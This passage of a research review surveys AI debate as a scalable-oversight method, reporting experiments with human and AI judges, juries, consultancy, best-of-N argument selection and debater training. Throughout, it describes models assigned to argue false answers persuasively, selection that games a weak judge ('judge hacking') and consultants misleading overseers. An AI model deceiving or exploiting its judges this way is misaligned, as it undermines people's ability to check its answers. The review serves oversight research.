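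Carro and colleagues wanted judges with weaker beliefs than most people have about COVID-19 and climate change, so they chose ten less familiar developments, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and lab-grown embryo models. They wrote ten questions on each development, and each question had one true and one false statement. For example, one true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false alternative is that the government funded exploratory research and gave up when the technology proved unviable. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft have never worked will find the false statement more plausible.

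They recruited English-speaking participants online and analysed responses from 507 of them. Each person first stated their beliefs about the general topic, then chose between the two statements and rated their confidence. People in the debate condition then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. The rise in human accuracy mentioned earlier, from 41.3% to 57.6%, came from the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate (p = .028). Among the 80 who talked to a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%.

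The two groups started from different levels of accuracy, and with groups this size the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. How people changed their minds is better evidence. Debate mostly moved people who were wrong. Of the 54 who were wrong beforehand, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. Consultancy moved people about equally in both directions, with 16 of the 39 who were wrong correcting themselves and 18 of the 41 who were right giving up the correct answer.

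Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although it did not improve their accuracy. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68. In the combined data from the debate and discussion conditions, confident verdicts were more often right. Of those given with a confidence of 75 or more, 74.0% were right, compared with 61.3% of all verdicts.

Even so, most people who began with a false belief about the general topic remained wrong. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after the debate and did not pass 48% in any of the experiment's conditions. Among people with a correct general belief, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The figures are consistent with debate weakening a prior belief without overcoming it.

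Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were 58.4% accurate, close to the accuracy of people who answered the question they had read about, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carried over. But 58.4% was also statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so it is weak evidence either way.

### AI judges gain less

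Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, and the results depended on the model. The judges in the table had no planted beliefs.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
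| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 gained significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, lost almost 25 points and fell to about chance. The other two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also lost accuracy, though not significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with a consultant than with a debate, falling from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041).

Carro and colleagues think the models had little to gain from debate because the relevant facts were probably in their training data. They contrast this with the hidden-story experiments of Khan and colleagues, where an AI judge couldn't know the answer in advance and started close to chance. On this view, debate helps most when it gives a judge new information, and less when the judge has to change its mind. That also fits the early reading experiments. But it doesn't explain why some judges got worse, since a model that already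 knows the answer should at least be able to ignore a bad argument for the other side, which the small models in particular could not do.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also gave some AI judges a prompt stating a true or false belief about the general topic. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate pushed both groups towards the belief they had been given. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Neither shift was significant, but GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, and its accuracy with a false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Two strong speeches apparently gave each judge more reasons to keep its belief. Other models reacted differently. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

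A prompted belief may not be a good model of a real one. The prompt told the judges to answer from an assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the argument.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues used the same debates to test whether groups judge better than individuals, a possible remedy for judges' errors that others had discussed only in theory. They formed 72 human juries by grouping people in threes after they had read the same debate. The accuracy of the juries' majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence gave the study's best result for human judges, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 for both increases).

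Letting people discuss the debate made no clear difference to their accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading it. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person talked with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. People were more confident after both kinds of discussion without being clearly more accurate, much as they were after consultancy.

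The researchers built AI juries of three or seven judges and gave a bare majority of each jury either the true or the false belief. In the uniform juries, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. In the mixed juries, the judges came from five models and had different demographic personas. The judges read the debate, gave a verdict, discussed it over three rounds and gave a final verdict.

In uniform panels, the judges tended to follow the majority. With three judges, those in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, and those in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Forced consensus lowered overall accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). The drop came from panels in which most judges held the true belief, which should have been the easy cases. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

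In uniform panels, minority judges with the right answer also gave way more often than those with the wrong one. With three judges, correct minorities abandoned their answer 25.8% of the time, while mistaken minorities adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The correct judges had started the discussion more confident than the mistaken ones, so doubt doesn't explain why they gave way. In mixed panels, mistaken minorities gave way more often, 25.8% of the time with three judges and 27.8% with seven, compared with 18.7% and 11.1% for correct minorities.

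Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The evidence for that reading is thin. The difference between correct and mistaken minorities was not statistically significant when they controlled for confidence on both sides (p = .22). The contrast between uniform and mixed panels was clear with seven judges (p < .001) but not with three (p = .21). They also offer a less worrying explanation, that the judges with a false belief held on to their instructions more firmly. Each judge argued for a belief it had been told to hold, so none was lying, and none was rewarded for convincing the others. The result does show that copies of one model are poor checks on one another, since they conform whether or not the majority is right.

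Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven mixed judges from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), but the accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges in the mixed panels differed in both model and persona, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Enlarging a panel from three to seven judges did not significantly improve final accuracy in any condition, which fits the earlier argument that adding judges can't remove the errors they share.

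### Cooperation in place of argument

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the two models try to settle their disagreement themselves instead of trying to persuade a judge. Each model reads the other's argument, looks for the specific point on which they differ (the "crux"), and may keep its own answer or adopt the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer. The idea comes from human mediation, in which a mediator helps two parties reach agreement without ruling for either.

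Jiang and colleagues tested their method on 620 hard multiple-choice questions from three expert-level benchmarks, keeping only questions on which the two expert models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each expert defended its original answer and couldn't change it, so no model was assigned to lie. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that their method reached 62.1% accuracy, against 49.2% for debate, but this difference is easier to interpret alongside the other results.

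| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge after separate arguments from both experts | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger expert's own answer, no judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

One of the two experts was always right, so choosing between their answers by coin flip would give 50% accuracy. Debate did no better than that, which makes it a very low baseline, and it did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments with no exchange. Disagreement resolution beat the separate arguments by about five points on average, but the whole gain came from the GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 pair. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it did almost three points worse. Always accepting the stronger expert's answer would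 have beaten every method on average. A supervisor could have learned which expert to trust, because the same model in each pair was stronger on all three benchmarks.

The judge contributed little. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore depended almost entirely on whether the expert with the right answer persuaded the one with the wrong answer. Often the reverse happened. When GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, 36.1% of GPT-4o's changes of answer were from a correct answer to a wrong one. Persuasion still affected the outcome, but it now took place between the experts, where the supervisor had less influence.

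Both experts sincerely held the positions they defended, yet on the hardest benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the judges were right in only 33% to 44% of cases after a debate, depending on the pair and the judge. These weak judges could not check the answers, and they did worse than a coin flip between the two answers would have. Stronger judges did better. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 pair with more capable judges, debate beat disagreement resolution by about three points.

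Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably. They acknowledge that a dishonest model would undermine their method as much as it would undermine debate. They ran both methods only with models that were already trained, and used neither for training.

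## Experiments that selected the most persuasive arguments

Researchers can learn something about how training would change a debater without training it. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N versions of an argument, a second model picks the one a judge would find most convincing, and only that version is used. The debater stays the same, but it argues as if it had become better at winning. Khan and colleagues used this method to vary how persuasive debaters were, and found that judges were more often right when the debaters were more persuasive. This is the best-known result against the pessimists' prediction.

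### Choosing one argument out of sixteen

The debates ran for three rounds on QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see, and both debaters wrote at the same time in each round. For best-of-16, a debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and software marked which quotations appeared in the story. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo then read each version without access to the story and gave a probability that the debater's answer was right. The version with the highest probability went into the debate. The opponent's argument for that round didn't exist yet, so the researchers used "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong" as a placeholder.

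In one example, a debater argues that a story's narrator doesn't see a man called Gorb as a hero. One version of the argument quotes the narrator refusing to be swindled and curtly saying goodbye, and the selecting model gave the answer a probability of 99.98%. Another version quotes the narrator's suspicion that Gorb is an Earthman posing as an alien to get a job. The model gave the answer 95.4% with that version, so the first was selected. The model wasn't told which answer was correct, and both debaters had the same instructions except for the answer they had to defend.

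Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement. A critic that can read the story writes several criticisms of a debater's draft, a second model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. This made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-N did better with the same number of model calls. The researchers suggest that writing useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

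### Twenty debaters and three judges

The researchers built 20 debaters from four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3) by varying the amount of selection and critique. Playing every pair would have taken 190 matches, so they ran a Swiss tournament, which matches players with similar records. It took 40 matches of 291 questions each, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, setting Claude 2.1 without any selection at zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had an average rating of 141 across three AI judges, compared with 79 for Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the researchers measured how often the judge chose the correct answer.

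In such a match, expected judge accuracy depends only on the debater's truth advantage, so greater persuasiveness helps the judge only if it increases that advantage. The table shows three ways a hypothetical debater could become more persuasive. Each adds 100 points on average, so the debater's overall win rate against other debaters would improve by about the same amount in all three cases.

| Hypothetical debater | Rating for correct answers | Rating for incorrect answers | Judge accuracy against its own copy |
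|---|---|---|---|
| Before any selection | 50 | −50 | 64% |
| Both ratings rise equally | 150 | 50 | 64% |
| Arguing for the truth improves more | 200 | 0 | 76% |
| Arguing for falsehood improves more | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Contrary to the pessimists' prediction, Khan and colleagues found that debaters with higher overall ratings gained a larger advantage from arguing for the true answer. The judge was also more accurate when these debaters faced copies of themselves.

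Much of this pattern comes from differences between models. The base model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness, and a model that understands a story better will both win more debates and find better evidence for the truth. Comparing GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore reveals little about what happens when one model gets better at pleasing judges. The more relevant comparison keeps the model fixed and raises N, the number of candidate arguments from which the most persuasive is selected. Khan and colleagues did this with Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, and judge accuracy also rose.

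Selection increased persuasiveness by widely varying amounts. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beat the same model without selection 77% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 beat its best-of-4 version only 53% of the time, and best-of-32 did no better than best-of-16.

### Judges that selection had not targeted

In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates, so selection might only have found phrases that happen to work on GPT-4-Turbo. To check this, the researchers gave the same transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Judge accuracy still rose with the debaters' ratings, though these weaker judges were less accurate throughout and worse at telling good debaters from bad. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 won 18% of its debates against the best-of-32 version of GPT-4-Turbo when GPT-4-Turbo judged, and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

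There were small signs that selection had tailored the arguments to one judge. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked fourth in the tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues think this is probably because the other judges have different preferences from the model that picked the arguments.

They also ran the test the other way round, with GPT-4-Base (a version not trained to follow instructions) selecting arguments and GPT-4-Turbo judging. Accuracy was lower than when GPT-4-Turbo did both, and the link between rating and accuracy was weaker. Selecting arguments with the judge itself gave the best results here, although on the pessimists' account it should be the most dangerous arrangement, because it targets that judge's own mistakes. A likely reason is that GPT-4-Base was poor at telling good arguments from bad, since it strongly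 favoured the answer in a particular position.

All three judges were language models of the same period, so they may share errors. A second judge can detect a trick only if the trick doesn't also work on that judge.

### More persuasive consultants mislead more

In consultancy, by contrast, the same selection method lowered judge accuracy as N rose, and consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones. The table compares final accuracy when the speaker was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16.

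| Judge's source of information | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% |

The last human figure comes from the people who tested the original QuALITY questions. Khan and colleagues treat 89% as a lower bound because they kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. The AI figures in the table come from 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy on the larger set of 400.

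Khan and colleagues suggest that wrong consultants gained more from selection because of RLHF. Developers have trained these models to be honest, so they start out good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, and selection gives them a chance to find deceptive approaches they wouldn't normally use.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, though, because half the consultants defend wrong answers. A judge who believes 90% of consultants can be right at most 60% of the time. Debate has no such limit, because one side wins whenever the other loses.

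In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led the earlier experiment with human debaters, pointed out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time and called it far too exploitable. The difference between debate and consultancy is therefore real, but it partly reflects how easily this one judge was persuaded. Consultancy would have looked better with a judge that knew consultants lied half the time and acted on it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which went on to train the debaters themselves, used a judge trained to have well-calibrated confidence.

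### Did the trend hold for human judges?

Khan and colleagues recruited and trained 30 people, then kept as judges the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. They avoided selecting judges by accuracy, because a supervisor who needs debate wouldn't have the correct answers. In the main test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read the transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the speakers between rounds (p = 0.048). Questioning the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

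These results show that debate helped people, but not that more persuasive debaters helped them more, because every speaker in the main test used best-of-16. In the paper's one direct test of that on humans, reported in an appendix, people judged debates in which a weaker model argued against a copy of itself. The two models tested were Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Judges were less accurate with both than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy in debates without questioning ranged from 86% to 92%.

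That fits the trend, but the test compares three different models on different questions, so it can't separate persuasiveness from general ability. The two weaker debaters also produced very similar accuracy, although their ratings differed by 139 points, more than twice the 62 points separating Claude 2.1 from GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers conclude that people and AI judges differ in what persuades them.

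In their preliminary experiments, they tried GPT-4 models over several weeks with no selection, best-of-4, critique-and-refinement, and finally best-of-16. Accuracy stayed within the same range of 86% to 92%. The questions, prompts and word limits also changed, so these figures could hide a modest effect of selection. Still, no one has shown that selecting more persuasive arguments from one fixed model made these human judges more accurate. The evidence for that part of the claim comes from AI judges.

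The team also read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose wrongly. Judges erred in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, and in 26% it had failed to respond properly to its opponent. Judges had misread the debate or missed evidence in 25%, and had followed a wrong intuition in 5%. One verdict could have several causes. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge couldn't get the consultant to produce the passage that would have exposed the consultant.

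So the dishonest debaters won mostly because their honest opponents argued poorly, not because they were especially manipulative. This conclusion is uncertain because the researchers defined the categories and did the coding themselves, and because judges swayed by a skilful presentation may not mention it in their explanations. But if poor use of evidence is the main cause, better debaters should reduce judges' errors, which is consistent with the trend among AI judges.

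### Quotations did much of the work

Stronger debaters used more verified quotes, chose longer ones and made up fewer quotes. Selection probably favoured these habits because the instructions told both the debaters and the judge that verified quotes mattered. Among the human judges who answered a feedback survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Under these conditions, debaters get better at winning by getting better at finding passages in the story, and more passages usually support the correct answer.

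Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by running three kinds of debate, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. Debaters could use only quotations in the first, only their own words in the second, and both in the third.

- With only their own words, debaters defending wrong answers could lie more easily, and judge accuracy was lower than in the ordinary debates.
- With only quotations, accuracy was much higher than in the ordinary debates.

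Adding the debaters' own arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate, because the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer more. This is the paper's most awkward finding for supporters of debate, since the harm came from the persuasive prose that interprets the evidence. The researchers kept that prose because it made the debates easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models. The early reading experiments of Parrish and colleagues had a similar result, in which quotations helped human judges and arguments added nothing.

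The two findings are compatible. Selection raised the accuracy of debates as a whole because the arguments it favoured carried better evidence. If the judge had been unable to check quotations, selection would have had to reward something else. The paper doesn't report how the link between persuasiveness and accuracy changes when quotations are missing. That experiment would be the most informative about debates on questions without checkable evidence.

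### Tricks that the researchers blocked in advance

The judges had weaknesses that selection could have exploited, and the researchers found several while preparing the tournament.

When the researchers asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, rated the longer ones higher, even when the shorter ones were more truthful. Critique-and-refinement had at first seemed to improve the debaters, but it also made their arguments longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the refinement or the extra length was winning debates. They then asked for 100-word arguments and rejected any shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

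Fake quotations were another problem. Under the first version of its instructions, the AI judge gave quotes that the software had marked as unverified as much weight as verified ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions until the judge trusted a side less when its quotes were changed to unverified ones. AI judges also favoured answers in certain positions, so the researchers had the judge read every transcript twice, the second time with the order swapped.

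These precautions were sensible, and anyone training debaters would take them too. But they limit how well the result tests the pessimists' claim that optimisation finds a judge's systematic errors. Before optimisation began, the researchers read transcripts and ran side experiments to find the errors that were easiest to exploit, and removed them. Persuasion and truth were correlated once the known errors were gone, but a judge of harder questions may have errors that its developers don't notice.

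Taking a majority vote over several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on the same debate cut its mistakes by 19%, but using more than three votes brought no further gain. Most of the remaining mistakes were therefore probably systematic, which debaters could learn to exploit in training. In consultancy, voting slightly reduced accuracy.

AI judges did best after one or two rounds of debate. GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly worse after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high for up to six rounds but didn't improve. The main reply to the pessimists depends on debaters rebutting each other, but the later rounds, where they do this, didn't help the AI judges.

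### How far the result reaches

Best-of-16 is a mild form of optimisation because it can only choose among arguments that the model already writes fairly often. Suppose a model uses a manipulative phrase once in 1,000 arguments, and the selecting model always picks it. The phrase will appear among 16 versions about 1.6% of the time, so it will hardly affect the results. Reinforcement learning would reward the phrase each time it appeared, and the model could come to use it in almost every debate. Best-of-N can show how moderate optimisation changes a model's arguments, but not where much stronger optimisation would lead.

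Debaters assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded, even when their instructions told them not to. When the researchers gave these debaters tips on deception, judge accuracy went up, usually because the debaters admitted they were defending the wrong answer. Such concessions inflate judge accuracy in any single debate, but they probably don't explain the upward trend in accuracy, because a concession loses and selection would discard it. Selection should therefore have made the arguments for wrong answers more competent, yet accuracy still rose. The experiment can't show how a model with real skill at deception, or a reason to use it, would have fared.

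The domain matters as much. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY after debate had failed elsewhere. They first had GPT-4 debate itself before a GPT-4 judge on ten standard question sets, with no text hidden from the judge. Debate was less accurate than the best method of asking the model directly on every set except TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Debate also gave no improvement with GPT-4 as debater and the weaker Claude 2 as judge. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive argument.

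The researchers report these failures and give plausible reasons for them. GPT-4 already scored above 70% on most of the sets, which left little room for improvement, and Claude 2 may have been too weak a judge. The paper's title doesn't limit its claim to one dataset, but the researchers measured the relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy only on QuALITY, where the judge can't answer alone and the evidence comes in short passages that software can check.

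### Selecting solutions, critiques and rebuttals

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, by the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026), describes a second experiment, which drops the multiple-choice format and the hidden text. It tests how a model's own answers change when selection rewards the answers that win. The group measures proposer accuracy, the share of selected answers that are correct. This is closer to the purpose of debate than judge accuracy, since developers want a system that gives right answers after training. A judge can make many mistakes and still improve the proposer, provided it prefers correct answers often enough.

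The questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs from miniF2F, written in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. The main experiment used 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only sometimes. For each question, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals of each critique. As the critic, it had to argue that the solution was wrong, even when it was correct. This came to over 52,000 texts and about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether each solution was correct.

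Because the researchers had stored so many texts, they could calculate the effect of any amount of selection without generating more. If they rank a pool of 50 solutions by score, best-of-n picks the solution ranked r from the bottom with probability (r/50)^n − ((r−1)/50)^n. The top solution has a 2% chance of being picked with no selection, 18% with best-of-10 and 33% with best-of-20. The researchers could also strengthen the proposer and the critic separately. For each solution, the critic first chooses the critiques that most lower the judge's score. The proposer then chooses the solutions that score best after those critiques.

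When the judge saw only the solution, the effect of stronger selection depended on the task. On the grid puzzles, proposer accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, solutions won more often as selection increased, but fewer of them were correct. This judge hacking occurred without any training and appeared with as little as best-of-10 selection.

Adding a critic mostly fixed the problem. On the programming problems and the proofs, the judge approved fewer solutions, and those it approved were more often correct. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles. Longer texts don't fully explain these gains, because giving the proposer an equal amount of extra thinking helped less on both tasks.

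The results on proofs were different. When the proposer could answer the critic, it won more often but its accuracy fell. Extra thinking alone helped more than debate. A defence that persuades the judge to accept a bad proof is a small example of what the pessimists predicted, although the judge on these tasks could in principle have checked the proof directly.

Making the critic or the rebuttal more persuasive added almost nothing. A critic that was only prompted to attack the solution did about as well as one that always used its best attack out of ten.

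| Judge's score for the solution | No critic | Ordinary critique | Strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution that looks right | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Correct solution that looks clumsy | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Without a critic, selection picks the wrong solution. An ordinary critique puts the correct one ahead, and a stronger critique only widens that lead. A later comment under the post reported a similar pattern. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while searching for the strongest critique helped little except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

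The finding supports criticism as a safeguard more clearly than it supports competition between debaters. Irving and colleagues expected honesty to come from two players who both get better at winning, but in this experiment most of the benefit came from a critic that didn't improve. Similarly, almost all the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiment came from the critic's opening statement. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post with matching findings on code and logic, cautions that rebuttals may still be useful for training.

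The null result is also weak evidence that stronger critics don't help. With so few questions, the uncertainty grew as selection became stronger, and Arcadia Alignment says that its method can't detect small gains. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding a specific input on which the program failed. On one problem, where even the best critic couldn't find such an input, choosing the most persuasive critique made things worse.

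In one published transcript, the judge may have checked very little. The problem asks how many random moves a walker needs, on average, to visit every point on a tree with several equal arms. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single sample answer. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic worked through this case, also got 6, and concluded that the formula happened to be right there, so the judge put the chance that the solution was correct at 0.59. In a strong critique, the critic claimed that the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

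The true answer is 5. The first move reaches one end, and after that each pair of moves has an even chance of reaching the other end, which takes four more moves on average. The formula was wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it relied on a number that was also wrong. In this case selection favoured a confident miscalculation that happened to support the truth. If the formula had given 5, the same critique would have been an equally convincing argument against a correct result.

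Sonnet 4.6 also worked without its reasoning mode, to save money. Critics therefore often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that could think first might gain more from selection. Best-of-N also starts afresh on every question, so it can't reveal a habit that a model learns on one question and then uses on all the others. According to Arcadia Alignment, only full training runs could reveal such universal judge hacking.

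## Experiments that trained debaters to win

The pessimists' prediction is about training, which best-of-N selection only approximates. Since 2023, a few teams have trained language models over many steps by rewarding them for winning debates. Their experiments provide evidence on whether the models' answers improved and whether their arguments became more honest. The answers could improve even if the debates were full of bluffs, and developers would use only the opening answer after training.

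### Training debaters on assigned sides

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters to win. Versions of Claude 2 debated questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without reading its opponent's, because the models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with each other. The winning argument earned a reward equal to the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the losing argument got a penalty of the same size. The judge was trained at the same time, on 1,586 questions with known answers, to pick the right answer after reading the arguments.

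After 50 training steps, judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without arguments stayed at about 67%, so the trained judge had not simply memorised facts about the stories. The debaters also won more often as training went on. But for any given version of the judge, stronger debaters did not clearly make it more accurate, which suggests that most of the gain came from training the judge. Radhakrishnan thought the models of the time were probably too weak to show the effect.

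Accuracy also fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, because the better arguer often won even with the wrong answer. The judge with the most training was least affected. Self-play is meant to keep the debaters evenly matched, but they can still become unequal when the same model plays two different roles.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear benefit from training only the debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and again hid the QuALITY story from the judge. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier experiments and then left it unchanged. Before fine-tuning, it had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, though only half of the consultants were right.

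The debater first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. The researchers then trained it with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that shows a model pairs of its own outputs and makes the better one more likely. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer at the end. Standard DPO records only which speech did better, but this variant also used the size of the difference. It trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

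P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r1 − r2))).

If the judge is 80% confident after the first speech and 60% confident after the second, the training target is an 80% preference for the first. If the judge is 61% and 60% confident, the target is 52%, so the model learns almost nothing from a difference that is probably noise.

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version trained only by imitation. On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater (p < 10⁻⁶). The debaters' reward depended only on the judge's confidence, so they became more useful to the judge without learning which answers were correct.

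### Why the trained consultants did not help

Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants with the same method. The judge sided with the consultant in 36% of cases at the start and about half by the end, but became no more accurate. To find out why debate did better, the researchers tested two more versions of consultancy in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
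|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge was nine points more accurate with a debate than with one consultant, and seven of those points came from hearing the case for both answers and comparing them directly. The consultants never saw each other's speeches, so rebuttals can explain at most the other two points. The judge was also as accurate after one-round debates, which allowed no rebuttals, as after two-round debates. The debaters may have rebutted each other poorly, or the judge may have ignored the rebuttals. Either way, this experiment gives little support to the idea that an opponent protects the judge by exposing tricks.

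Having an opponent may still have changed what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though the results varied so much that this drop was barely significant. In a trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations were repeated from its first. A judge comparing two arguments can easily notice when only one contains evidence, but a judge reading a single consultant has nothing to compare it with, so repetition and unsupported claims can work.

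The researchers then gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. Its judgments gave the different versions of the debater win rates that correlated almost perfectly with those from the original judge (0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

More quotations make an argument more informative, but they don't make it honest, since debaters defending wrong answers quote the story too. Both experiments also assigned debaters their sides, so they can't show whether training would lead a model to choose correct answers. Testing that requires letting the model pick its own answer.

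### Letting the model choose its answer

In 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The model played two roles, a generator that solved a problem and a critic that criticized the solution. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. On its own, the judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

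The generator's reward was its share of the judge's votes (r), and the critic's was 1 − r. The judge decided only whether the final answer was correct. In debate training, the researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress. They compared debate with two other kinds of training. One was RLAIF, with the same judge and no critic. The other rewarded the model whenever a program confirmed that its answer matched the known one, which gave an approximate upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

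To track the judge they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a series of yes-or-no verdicts matches the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge approves, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it approves, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The table shows three hypothetical judges evaluating the same 100 solutions, 70 of which are correct.

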